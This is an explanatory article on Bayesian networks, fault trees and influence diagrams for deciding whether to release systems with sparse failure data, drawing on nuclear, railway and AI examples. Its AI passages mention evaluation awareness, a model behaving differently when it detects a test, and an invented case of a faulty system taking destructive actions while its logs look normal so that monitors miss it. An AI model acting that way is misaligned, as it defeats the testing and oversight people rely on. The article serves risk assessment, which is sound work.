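# Bayesian decision models with explicit utilities for releasing advanced systems when few failures have been observed

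## The release decision and the ideas behind the models

Bayesian decision models are methods for choosing under uncertainty. Analysts can use them to decide whether to put a new system into service when its worst failures have happened rarely or never. An analyst links the causes of failure, the safeguards, the consequences and the benefits in a single network of probabilities, assigns each outcome a number for how good or bad it would be, and works out which action scores best on average. The methods come from nuclear engineering, decision analysis and computer science, and researchers now also apply them to advanced AI systems. The release decision is a choice between full release, restricted release, further testing and holding the system back.

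In 2001 the software-risk researchers Norman Fenton and Martin Neil posed a version of this choice from outside AI, in which a nuclear regulator has to rule on a new software protection system for a reactor. The regulator can have the plant deploy the system, deploy it with changes, keep the old system, or close. This kind of protection system detects when a reactor has moved outside its safe limits, shuts it down, and helps the operators keep it safe afterwards (Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, 1997, *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*).

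The regulator needs to know more than how likely the new software is to fail. Suppose it fails once in every 10,000 occasions on which the reactor needs it. Approving it would make a failure ten times less likely if the old system fails once in 1,000 occasions, but ten times more likely if the old system fails once in 100,000. The regulator also has to consider the consequences of a failure, which are an outage if a backup catches it and a release of radiation if nothing does. A third option is to close the plant, which would remove most of the danger but also all of the electricity.

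Licensing practice already considers more than probability alone. Fenton and colleagues report that engineers classify the faults that could start an accident, such as a pipe break, by expected frequency, and that each class has an upper limit on the radiological consequences of any single fault. Frequent faults must lead to little or no radiation. These limits take account of frequency and harm, but not the value of the plant's output or the risk of continuing to use old equipment.

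### The basic ideas in one small case

*A Review of Representation Issues and Modeling Challenges with Influence Diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2011) uses a textbook problem to compare ways of diagramming decisions. An electric utility can build a reactor of advanced design, a reactor of conventional design, or nothing. The conventional reactor has a 0.98 chance of success, which earns $8 billion, and a 0.02 chance of failure, which loses $4 billion. The advanced reactor earns $12 billion if it succeeds, loses $6 billion in a limited accident and loses $10 billion in a major one. Before choosing, the firm may spend $1 billion to test the advanced reactor's components.

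| How the advanced reactor would turn out | Probability before the test | Chance of a bad result | Chance of a good result | Chance of an excellent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.660 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.818 |
| Limited accident | 0.244 | 0.288 | 0.565 | 0.147 |
| Major accident | 0.096 | 0.313 | 0.437 | 0.250 |

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. For example, the 0.818 in the top row is the probability of an excellent test result given that the reactor would succeed. The last three columns form a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each test result for every state of the variable the result depends on.

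The firm, though, wants to reason in the other direction. It will see a test result and wants to know about the reactor. Bayes' rule does the reversal:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(evidence)

The prior is the probability held before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the updated probability. For an excellent result, multiplying each prior by the matching figure in the last column gives 0.660 × 0.818 = 0.540, 0.244 × 0.147 = 0.036, and 0.096 × 0.250 = 0.024. These add up to 0.600, the overall chance of an excellent result. The posterior probability of success is then 0.540 / 0.600 = 0.90, up from 0.66 before the test.

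A Bayesian network applies the same reasoning on a larger scale. It is a graph without loops, in which nodes are uncertain variables and arrows show which variables each probability is conditional on. The reactor case has two nodes, each with its own probability table, and an arrow from the reactor's outcome to the test result. In a bigger network, missing arrows reduce the number of probabilities needed, because each one amounts to a claim that two variables have no direct dependence. A full table for ten yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. If no variable has more than three parents (nodes with arrows running directly into it), the network's tables need at most 80. The probability of any combination is the product of the entries that apply to it, one from each table.

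An influence diagram adds nodes for decisions and utilities to a Bayesian network. An arrow from a variable to a decision node means that the decision maker will know the variable's value when choosing. The utility firm's diagram has two decisions, whether to test and what to build, and an arrow from the test result to the building decision.

Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is to a stated decision maker, on a scale that allows averaging over chances. The expected utility of an option is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

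EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × U(outcome)

Bielza and colleagues set the firm's utility equal to its profit. Without a test, the conventional reactor has an expected utility of 0.98 × 8 − 0.02 × 4 = 7.76, in billions of dollars, and the advanced one only 5.496. An excellent test result raises the advanced reactor's expected utility to 10.04, which makes it the better choice, while a good result lowers it to 0.65. A bad result means that an accident is certain, and the nuclear regulator would refuse a licence. The best plan is to test, build the advanced reactor if the result is excellent, and otherwise build the conventional one. This plan is worth 9.13 before the cost of the test and 8.13 after it. The value of information, which is what the firm gains from learning the result before it decides, is 9.13 − 7.76 = 1.37, or $1.37 billion, before the cost of the test.

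After an excellent test result, the advanced reactor is still the better choice under the model, even though its chance of an accident is 10% and the conventional reactor's is 2%. A rule based only on the probability of failure would have favoured the conventional design. But the calculation counts only the firm's losses. If a major accident cost $70 billion instead of $10 billion, as it might with neighbours' losses included, the conventional reactor would be the better choice even after an excellent test. The two designs break even at about $67 billion. The people who set the utilities therefore influence the decision as much as those who supply the probabilities.

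### Why failure data are sparse

The conventional reactor's 0.98 chance of success comes from experience, but the advanced reactor's 0.66 is assumed in the problem. Nobody has that kind of experience with a new design, or with most systems whose release is in dispute.

The most obvious reason failure data are scarce is that the system is new. Nuclear engineers can use the operating records of similar plants to estimate how often pipes break, but newly written control software has no such records. Fenton and colleagues point out that when a plant operator commissions new software instead of buying an existing product, the assessor can usually follow the design work as it happens. This provides evidence about the staff's competence, the pressure they are under and how thoroughly they check their work. Because this evidence doesn't include failure counts, the assessor needs a model of how it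 relates to failure to estimate a probability of failure.

Severe failures are also rare even in systems that have run for a while, because designers add safeguards to prevent them. A test of practical length will therefore usually end without one.

A software update produces, strictly speaking, a different system, so the old version's record applies to the new one only as far as the two are alike. With AI systems, the differences between versions can be large. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, lists rapid growth in capability among the features that set AI apart from traditional safety-critical industries, because an improvement in the underlying system can suddenly shift the probabilities of harm.

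The harm an AI system does also depends on who uses it, for what, and against which defences, and a laboratory test reproduces little of that. Workshop participants were worried about evaluation awareness as well, the possibility that a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test. If that happens, a clean test record is weaker evidence of how the model behaves in use than the number of tests would suggest.

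Real-world incident reports could fill part of the gap, but Jackson and colleagues found them incomplete and biased. Developers have reason to publicise successes and keep quiet about failures. Many reports show that something went wrong but not which tools or capabilities were involved. In cybersecurity, the common vulnerability trackers typically do not record an AI system's contribution, even when other sources confirm it. As attackers adopt AI for routine work, data on attacks without it also become harder to find, which makes it harder to estimate how much difference AI makes.

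Classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can list the ways a system may fail. The reactor problem has three rows, and the firm knows that there are three. Jackson and colleagues argue that this assumption is a poor fit for a general-purpose AI system in an open-ended setting. An analyst may lack whole rows of the table as well as the numbers in them, and more data of the same kind would not solve this problem.

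Advocates of Bayesian networks often present them as the answer to scarce data. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes the typical argument that regression models generally need large historical datasets, whereas a network needs no history of catastrophes because researchers can lay out the conditions that would lead to one. This is correct, though incomplete. Perhaps nobody has ever seen a reactor's protection software fail just as a coolant pipe bursts, but engineers have records of burst pipes and can test the software's response to a simulated one. A network lets them combine the records with the test results.

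Somebody still has to supply a number for each step that has no record, and Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no data to calibrate on. The steps may also fail together. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that could be correlated, and a model with ten quantities has forty-five such pairs. According to the same paper, most current AI risk models assume that there are no such correlations, and the assumption is rarely justified. A network does not make up for the missing data, but it requires the modeller to write down each guess separately, so a critic can find it and change it.

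### Where the methods came from

Fault trees and event trees are the oldest of the methods behind these models. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of both methods to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event, called the top event, such as damage to the reactor core, and works backwards through AND and OR gates to the component failures, human errors and outside events that could cause it. An event tree works forwards from an event such as a loss of coolant, splitting at each safety system according to whether that system works or fails, until every path reaches an outcome. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that outcome.

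Critics attacked the study's assumptions and calculations for years, but the approach survived, and the aerospace and chemical industries refined it. The trees produce a list of accidents with their probabilities, and other people used other tools to choose between courses of action.

The decision analysts had been working on such tools at the same time. In 1973 a group at the Stanford Research Institute began a project for the Defense Intelligence Agency on political conflicts in the Persian Gulf. The agency wanted to know whether the region deserved more intelligence resources, and the group tried to measure the value of the agency's information. Analysts usually used a decision tree, which has a separate path for every sequence of choices and events. Even the small reactor problem has 21 paths. The Gulf problem had too many scenarios to draw, according to *Comment on Influence Diagram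 Retrospective*, and the analysts conceived influence diagrams as a way to get smaller trees that needed fewer probabilities. They found that the diagrams also helped analysts, experts and policy makers talk to each other.

Bielza and colleagues credit an analyst named Miller with the graphical convention for influence diagrams and Ronald Howard with the name. They treat a paper by Howard and James Matheson as the pioneering publication. For some years, people converted the diagrams into decision trees to solve them. Ross Shachter published the first algorithm for evaluating the diagrams directly in 1986.

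Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s while working on a different problem, how a machine should reason with uncertain evidence. Artificial intelligence researchers had little contact with decision analysts in those years, and they developed their own rules for reading independence off a graph and their own software for the calculations. Bayesian networks turned out to be nearly the same as influence diagrams. *A Bayesian Approach to Learning Causal Networks* (2013) defines an ordinary Bayesian network as an influence diagram with no decision nodes.

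The same paper distinguishes that ordinary kind of network, whose arrows express only conditional independence, from causal networks, whose arrows follow cause and effect. An ordinary network can predict accidents well from a variable that accompanies them without causing them. But a regulator deciding on a release may also ask what would happen if the plant added a safeguard, and only a causal network can be used to predict the effect of that intervention. Pearl later developed the do-calculus, a mathematical framework for making such predictions.

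By the mid-1990s researchers were trying Bayesian networks on safety-critical software. Fenton and colleagues, most of them at City University in London, interviewed people who assessed nuclear software for safety authorities and tried to turn their reasoning into a network. This meant defining the variables, some of them rather abstract, stating which variables depend on which, and filling in a conditional probability table for every node. The evidence ranged from specification documents to the companies' reputations and the commercial pressures on them. An assessor could reuse the network as evidence came in, because any variable can be either an observation or the thing to estimate.

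The paper describes the network as work in progress, covering only the first stage of development. The network was meant to assess whether the computer system specification was adequate. It did not include the assessor's final recommendation on whether to license the system, or the losses from a wrong recommendation. Fenton and Neil's regulator has four options, each with possible losses, and needs a model that includes both the decision and these losses.

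### What the models are called

A cause-consequence network is a Bayesian network that runs from causes through a top event and safeguards to consequences. A safeguard is any measure that prevents the top event or limits its consequences, and it can fail. Adding decision and utility nodes turns the network into an influence diagram.

"Cause-consequence Bayesian network" is not a standard name, and a search for it will miss most of the relevant work. Reliability engineers have long drawn cause-consequence diagrams, which join fault trees to the possible consequences of an event. The more familiar diagram today is the bow-tie, which has a fault tree to the left of a critical event and an event tree to the right. Bow-tie analysis developed separately from the methods for building Bayesian networks, as *Causal knowledge engineering* (2024) points out, but the two have since been combined. Khakzad,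 Khan and Amyotte (2013), in *Dynamic safety analysis of process systems by mapping bow-tie into Bayesian network*, translated a bow-tie into a Bayesian network because bow-ties are static and hard to update with new evidence such as near misses.

Names for these and related models vary by field. *On the use of the hybrid causal logic method* (Røed, Mosleh and colleagues, 2009) applied a combination of trees and Bayesian networks, called "hybrid causal logic", to offshore risk. Reliability researchers also use the "limited memory influence diagram", which does not make the usual assumption that the decision maker remembers every earlier observation and choice. The call for papers for *Application of Bayesian Networks to System Safety and Reliability* lists it alongside ordinary Bayesian networks. In early AI work, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) combined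 fault trees with influence diagrams and kept both names. "Belief network" and "Bayes net" mean a Bayesian network, and "decision network" usually means an influence diagram.

Some of these labels obscure differences in what a model can represent. A plain fault tree, for instance, cannot represent a decision or a value. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which formalism suits which class of AI risk, and they warn that comparing results becomes a problem when groups model the same scenario in different forms.

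## Building a network from causes to consequences

Analysts can convert most safety engineering diagrams into Bayesian networks, and much of the work is mechanical. Groups that modelled the same scenario in different forms can then compare their models node by node. The conversion also exposes independence assumptions that are easy to miss in the original diagrams. For a rare accident, a wrong independence assumption can change the answer more than an error in any single probability.

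### Fault trees

The gates of a fault tree connect the top event to basic events, which are failures that the analyst doesn't break down. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (2023) describes three kinds of gate. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur. The event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does, and a k-of-N gate requires at least k of its N inputs. For two independent events with probabilities p₁ and p₂, an AND gate gives a probability of p₁p₂ and an OR gate gives 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

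*Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (Portinale and Bobbio, 2013) gives a procedure for the translation and applies it to an industrial controller. The controller has three channels that process the same signal, a voter that passes on the majority result, and two power supplies. It fails if the voter fails, if at least two channels fail, or if both power supplies fail.

1. Each basic event becomes a root node, meaning a node without parents, and its failure probability becomes the node's prior.
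2. Each gate, together with the event above it, becomes one node, with arrows running into it from the gate's inputs.
3. The gate's logic becomes the node's conditional probability table, which at this stage contains only zeros and ones.

The tables below cover the two power supplies. The last column adds a spare supply that the controller shares with other systems and that is available 30% of the time.

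| Supply 1 | Supply 2 | Chance of losing power, AND gate | Chance with an OR gate instead | Chance with an AND gate and the spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| works | fails | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| fails | works | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| fails | fails | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

After 400,000 hours, each supply has a 0.126 chance of having failed, so the chance that both have failed is 0.016. The tree and the network both give a 0.2205 chance that the whole controller has failed. They must agree because, as *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019) points out, the priors on the basic events determine every other probability when a network only copies a tree's logic. The network becomes more general than the tree in the last column, where one entry is between 0 and 1. The spare lowers the controller's chance of failure only slightly, to 0.2167, because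 loss of power contributed little to it.

*Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) defines a fault tree as a graph without loops in which an event may feed several gates, so it need not be a tree. In the controller, each channel's input unit also sends its signal to the other two channels, so the failure of one unit appears beneath all three. Engineers often draw such an event several times, but the network must have a single root node for it. An analyst who treated the copies as separate components would multiply the probabilities of events that always happen together.

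### Event trees and safeguards

An event tree starts from the event at which the fault tree ends. *Generalising Event Trees Using Bayesian Networks* (Bearfield and Marsh, 2005) uses an event tree from a safety study of an urban railway. The tree begins with a derailment on open track and covers seven events that may follow, including whether an extra rail holds the train, whether the train stays clear of the neighbouring line, whether its carriages fall over and, last, whether it collides with a second train. The paths end in twelve kinds of accident. Where several paths lead to the same kind, the analyst adds their probabilities.

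The probabilities on the later branches are conditional on earlier events. In this tree, for example, the chance that the train hits a structure beside the line depends on whether its carriages have fallen over. But the drawing doesn't show which earlier events affect a given branch. Bearfield and Marsh had met inexperienced users who did not realise that the probabilities were conditional.

In this translation, each event becomes a node with one state per outcome. A safeguard, for example, is an event with the states "works" and "fails". The consequence node has one state for each way the accident can end. The analyst draws an arrow from every event to every later event, then deletes an arrow if the later event has the same probabilities whatever the outcome of the earlier one. Arrows also run from the events to the consequence node, whose probability table contains only zeros and ones.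 After the deletions, the derailment network had just one arrow between events, from "carriages fall" to "hits structure".

A train that derails away from the neighbouring line cannot collide with a train on it, so the event tree has no branch for that collision. Translating the tree into a network fills such gaps with whatever probabilities let the analyst delete the most arrows. This is harmless when working forwards from the derailment to its consequences, but it can hide real dependences, and Bearfield and Marsh warn that the resulting network is unsuitable for working backwards from an accident to its causes. Someone who expects to update a release model after each incident should keep those arrows.

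Translating the tree also gave the two researchers a reason to ask its original author what the numbers were based on. The author named conditions such as the train's speed, the track's curvature and the density of objects beside the line, and these also became nodes. At more than 15 miles per hour, a derailed train stays clear of the neighbouring line with probability 0.75 on straight track and 0.29 on a severe curve. The original tree contained only the 0.29 because its author had a severely curved line in mind. An analyst who reused the tree for a straight line would have had no warning that the figure assumed a severe curve. The 0.75 was a new judgement by the same author, so the wider model depends on more guesses than the old one. *Generalizing event trees using Bayesian networks* (Marsh and Bearfield, 2008) later replaced the study's separate trees for different track locations with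 a single model.

### Joining the two sides

Bow-ties and cause-consequence diagrams both join the causes of an event to its consequences. The cause-consequence diagram dates back to Nielsen's 1971 report from the Danish research centre at Risø, *The cause/consequence diagram method as a basis for quantitative accident analysis*. It represents the course of an accident as a series of decision boxes, each showing whether a component works, and uses fault trees to trace the causes of failure. The usual calculation multiplies the separate probabilities of the events along each path. According to *Formal FT-based Cause-Consequence Reliability Analysis using Theorem Proving* (2021), this is valid if the events in the decision boxes are mutually independent. Failures of two safeguards that share a power supply would not be independent.

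Khakzad and colleagues join the two halves of a bow-tie at the top event. For a gasoline leak that may or may not ignite, the fault tree's network ends in a node for the leak. This node and a separate ignition node both point to a consequence node with the states "pool fire", "vapour cloud" and "safe". The bow-tie had no "safe" state because its right-hand side starts only after the leak has happened. The network also covers uneventful operation, which a decision about releasing a system must account for because most of the benefit comes from it.

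Written out, the product of table entries that gives a network's joint probability is:

P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × P(X₂ | parents of X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

In the gasoline example, if escaping fuel can create static electricity and so raise the chance of a spark, the joint probability is P(release) × P(ignition | release) × P(consequence | release, ignition). If the fuel has no effect on the chance of a spark, the middle term becomes P(ignition), and the network has no arrow from release to ignition.

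The same researchers also modelled a real accident, in which vapour from a mixing tank caught fire at a plant in Illinois in 2006 and killed one person. In their model, the plant's alarm fails with probability 0.0013 if the vapour ignites. If the vapour spreads without igniting, the alarm has less to detect and fails with probability 0.225. An analyst who used 0.0013 in both cases would understate the chance of an undetected vapour cloud by a factor of about 170.

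### What the network adds and what it lacks

Networks improve on ordinary fault trees partly because a variable can have more than two states. Events in a fault tree either happen or don't. An electrical component may fail open, which can be harmless, or fail short, which can be dangerous. A fault tree needs two events to represent this, plus a special gate to stop them occurring together, while a network needs only one node with three states. Portinale and Bobbio similarly model a power supply that can work, go dead or deliver too high a voltage and damage the processors it feeds. An arrow from the supply to each processor represents the damage, so the model allows for one supply causing several processors to fail together, whereas plain fault-tree analysis treats component failures as independent.

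A network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If the controller has failed, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the voter has failed from 0.026 to 0.026 / 0.2205 = 0.118, because a failed voter always causes the controller to fail. The probability that a given processor has failed rises from 0.175 to 0.384. Before the controller failure, an input unit was slightly more likely to be broken than an output unit (0.106 against 0.093), but afterwards the output unit is more likely to be broken (0.204 against 0.172), because the design has more redundancy on the input side.

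Evidence about minor accidents can change the estimated probability of a major accident that has never been observed. Khakzad and colleagues updated their plant model with four years of invented accident records, none of which included the worst outcome, a fire with high damage and a high death toll. The estimated probability of that outcome still rose by about four orders of magnitude, because the records raised the estimated probability of a vapour release, which the outcome requires. Since the records were invented, the size of the increase does not show how much the estimate would change for a real plant.

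Neither kind of diagram handles unlisted causes well. A network can include a leak probability, which is the chance that an event occurs when all its listed causes are absent. Portinale and Bobbio add a leak of 0.0001 to the controller and present it as a way to handle common causes of failure. The leak allows for an unknown cause of the top event, but it does not make two components fail together more often than their separate probabilities imply. To model that, the analyst needs a node for the shared cause, with arrows to both components, and so needs some idea of what the cause might be.

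Feedback is difficult to represent in a Bayesian network because the network cannot contain loops, and release decisions involve many of them. An incident leads operators to tighten their monitoring, which changes the chance of the next incident. A long period without incidents may encourage customers to rely on a system for riskier work. The standard extension is a dynamic Bayesian network, which has a copy of each variable for each period. Monitoring in January affects incidents in January, which affect monitoring in February, so no arrow points back in time. This makes the model larger and requires an arbitrary choice of period length, and feedback that occurs within a period can only be represented as an effect on the next one.

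### Keeping the tables small

A yes-or-no node with k yes-or-no parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' states. The table is larger when nodes have more states. A node with five states and two five-state parents has a table of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 entries, and few experts can give much thought to each one. Fenton and Neil, who posed the problem of the nuclear regulator, cut one table from 125 entries to 25.

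When a node has many parents, adding an intermediate node between it and some of them can shrink its probability table. The textbook chapter *Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks* calls this "divorcing" the parents and gives the example of a model that predicts the health of a missing person when searchers find them. In the original network, the temperature, the weather and the person's age, physical health and mental health were all parents of one node. The revised network combined temperature and weather into wind chill, made wind chill a cause of hypothermia, and summarised the personal factors in a node for the person's condition when lost.

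Adding an intermediate node can make the probability tables much smaller. If a node and its four parents each have five states, the node's table has 5⁵ = 3,125 entries. Combining two of the parents in an intermediate node, also with five states, replaces that table with two of 125 and 625 entries, 750 in all. The modeller then has to assume that those two parents affect the original node only through the intermediate one. If cold, still air and mild, windy air produce the same wind chill, the model treats them as equally dangerous, even if one is more dangerous than the other.

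Noisy-OR keeps the parents where they are and replaces the table with a formula. Each cause that is present gets its own chance pᵢ of producing the effect, and the effect is absent only if every one of them fails to produce it and the leak, l, does too:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − l) × Π (1 − pᵢ), with the product taken over the causes that are present

If the causes act independently, an effect with ten causes needs 11 probabilities instead of 1,024. In the controller, a power supply whose voltage is too high damages a given processor with probability 2/3. If both supplies have this fault, the probability of damage is 1 − (1/3 × 1/3) = 8/9.

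The noisy-OR formula is right only if the causes work separately. To check this, the textbook chapter suggests asking the expert whether having tuberculosis changes the way flu causes a severe cough, and whether flu changes the way tuberculosis does. If both answers are no, three numbers are enough, one for each disease and one for the background. Acid and alkali fail this test, since either can kill a person who swallows it but the two together may neutralise each other. The opposite case, where two weaknesses can each be tolerable alone but disastrous together, is more worrying for safety because a noisy-OR table built from their separate effects will understate the combined risk.

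Ranked nodes suit judgements on a scale, such as staff competence from "very low" to "very high". The modeller divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals, one for each state, and gives each parent a weight. Software then fills in the child's table from a bell curve that is cut off at 0 and 1 and centred on the weighted average of the parents. For a child with two parents, two weights and a figure for the spread are enough to produce all 125 entries. An average lets strength in one parent make up for weakness in another, which is often wrong for safety. For example, excellent alarms are little use if nobody is on duty to hear them. In such cases, a formula that gives most weight to the weakest parent is better.

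### Arrows that cause and arrows that define

Intermediate nodes introduce arrows that represent definitions rather than causes. Cold air causes hypothermia, for example, but wind chill is calculated from temperature and wind. The arrows into a consequence node are also definitional, because an uncontained incident is one that the safeguards failed to contain. Bearfield and Marsh draw definitional arrows as dotted lines and causal arrows as solid ones, which is a good convention to follow.

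A regulator might use a node called "quality of oversight", built from staffing, training and access to the system's logs. Setting this node to "high" in the model will lower the calculated probability of harm, but a developer can't raise "quality of oversight" directly. It has to hire people, train them or open up the logs, and these measures may affect harm differently even when they raise the composite score by the same amount. To estimate what an action would achieve, the regulator should therefore change the components and let the model recalculate the composite.

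The arrow should run from oversight to the audit report, because a bad report is evidence of weak oversight rather than part of it. It is easy to mistake a symptom for a component in this way, and if the arrow were reversed, the model would imply that a developer could make its system safer by obtaining a better report. *Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks* notes that arrows don't mathematically have to follow causal direction, but that causal arrows usually give a simpler network with fewer numbers to fill in.

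### A network for one release decision

Suppose a developer must choose between releasing a new AI system to everyone, making a restricted release to fewer customers for a narrower range of tasks, and not releasing it. The case and all its numbers are invented. The developer worries about one dangerous fault, which might cause the system to take destructive actions in certain unusual situations.

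The causal side of this network is shallower than the controller's. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains why. An advanced AI model gets its internal structure from fitting enormous numbers of variables to data, not from people designing parts that they can interpret one at a time, and its developers have no complete blueprint of it. An engineer can trace a controller's failure to a processor or a power supply, but the AI model's fault has to remain a single node.

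| Node | Parents | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Release option | none (a decision) | the developer chooses full or restricted release |
| Dangerous fault | none | present with probability 0.02 |
| Trigger within a year | release option | occurs with probability 0.5 under full release and 0.1 under restricted release |
| Incident (the top event) | fault, trigger | certain if the fault is present and the trigger occurs, otherwise impossible |
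| Monitoring | fault | fails with probability 0.2 if the fault is present and 0.01 if it is absent |
| Outcome | incident, monitoring | no incident, contained incident or uncontained harm, by definition |

The incident node is an AND gate, and monitoring is the only safeguard. Restricting the release makes the trigger less likely but does nothing about the fault itself, which is either in the system or not. For a given release option r, the joint probability is:

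P(fault) × P(trigger | r) × P(incident | fault, trigger) × P(monitoring | fault) × P(outcome | incident, monitoring)

The probability of uncontained harm within the year under full release is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.002, or one in 500. Under restricted release, it is 0.02 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500.

| Outcome within a year | Full release | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|
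| No incident | 0.990 | 0.9980 |
| Contained incident | 0.008 | 0.0016 |
| Uncontained harm | 0.002 | 0.0004 |

These figures do not yet favour either option, since the outcomes have no utilities and the table leaves out what customers would gain.

The arrow from the fault to the monitoring is easy to overlook. Suppose the developer tested its monitoring by staging incidents on systems it knew to be free of the fault, and the monitoring missed 1% of those incidents. Multiplying along the path with that figure gives a probability of uncontained harm under full release of 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0001, a twentieth of the correct value. The 1% figure is accurate for fault-free systems, but in this example only faulty systems cause real incidents. The fault also makes the monitoring more likely to miss them, perhaps because a faulty system's logs look normal while it does damage.

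Averaging the monitoring's failure rate over faulty and fault-free systems gives 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0138. Using this rate gives a probability of harm of 0.000138, which is still too low by a factor of more than 14. The analyst needs the failure rate given an incident, which is 0.2. An event tree with 0.2 on the appropriate branch would also produce the correct answer. The network's advantage is that the arrow requires the analyst to ask for two failure rates, so anyone who checks the table can see the gap between them.

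Railways have the same problem. In his thesis on railway risk, Bearfield uses the term "risk hotspot" for a place where unfavourable conditions coincide and several planned defences become more likely to fail together. Bearfield and Marsh acknowledge a gap of this kind in their derailment network. The network starts only after the derailment, but some of the conditions that influence what happens next also influence whether the train derails. If tight curves cause derailments, derailed trains will be on tight curves more often than trains in general, and a train that derails on a tight curve is less likely to stay clear of the neighbouring line.

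The developer could add a second monitor that also misses 20% of incidents in faulty systems. If the two monitors miss incidents independently, both miss an incident with probability 0.04, and the chance of uncontained harm under full release drops from 0.002 to 0.0004. If both read the same misleading logs and miss exactly the same incidents, the chance stays at 0.002. Testing each monitor separately cannot distinguish these cases, so the developer would have to test them together on systems that have the fault.

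## What a record of few or no failures can show

The developer in the invented example begins with a 0.02 probability that its system contains a dangerous fault. It could check that figure by running the system many times and counting the failures. If it finds none, its conclusion will depend on the number of trials, what it believed beforehand, and whether the trials would have exposed the fault.

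### The arithmetic of clean trials

Let p be the probability that a system fails in a single trial. If the trials are independent and p stays the same, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A system with p = 0.01 has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure, but only a 5% chance of completing 300. After 300 trials without a failure, an analyst can therefore use roughly 0.01 as a 95% upper bound on p, meaning that any higher value would produce such a record less than 5% of the time.

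In general, the bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n bound is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. A bound of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956 trials without a failure at 95% confidence, or 46,050 at 99%. A single failure raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n, so the 1-in-10,000 bound requires about 47,400 trials.

A Bayesian analyst also needs a prior over the possible values of p. The simplest is the uniform prior, which spreads the probability evenly between 0 and 1. Multiplying it by (1 − p)ⁿ and rescaling gives the posterior density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ, and the mean of that density is:

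E(p | n clean trials) = 1/(n + 2)

This is also the probability that the next trial fails.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on p | Posterior mean of p, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.030 | 0.0098 |
| 1,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0010 |
| 10,000 | 0.00030 | 0.00010 |
| 29,956 | 0.00010 | 0.000033 |

The bound is about three times the mean because it is a pessimistic value of p rather than an average. An expected utility calculation for a single use needs the mean. Someone who used the bound instead would overstate the risk about threefold without saying that the excess was a deliberate margin.

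The uniform prior is pessimistic, though it looks neutral. Before any testing, it implies an even chance that the first trial fails and only a 1 in 10,000 chance that p is below 1 in 10,000. Few developers would test a system they thought was that bad. The choice of prior makes little difference with a few thousand trials and an ordinary reliability target, but it largely determines the conclusion when the target is far beyond what anyone can test.

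### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

A well-known target of this kind in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. This is less strict than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined whether anyone could show that software met such a target before it went into service.

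They modelled failures as arriving at a constant but unknown rate, and gave the rate a prior with two parameters, a and b. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure:

P(no failure for a further t hours) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

The parameter b acts like hours of failure-free operation that the analyst credits to the system before the test starts. For an analyst with no prior belief, the expression reduces to t₀ / (t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing then has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a failure-free test of the same length, about 114,000 years.

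A strong prior can shorten the test, but the conclusion then comes from the prior. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours and the budget allows a 1,000-hour test. With a = 1, b has to be 999,000, so before the test the analyst must believe that the system has an even chance of surviving 999,000 hours.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered other sources such a belief might have. One is the developer's track record. If a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the analyst starts from a uniform prior, the probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a 1 in 12 chance of failure, even if the new project is like the old ones. Another source is redundancy, where several teams write separate versions of the software. The versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were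 independent, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Mathematical proofs are better evidence, but a proof concerns a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. Together, these sources support a stronger claim than any one of them does, but in Littlewood and Strigini's view they still don't support a failure rate close to one in a billion hours.

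Finding and fixing faults has a similar limit. In data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free hours before the repair don't fully count as evidence about the repaired system.

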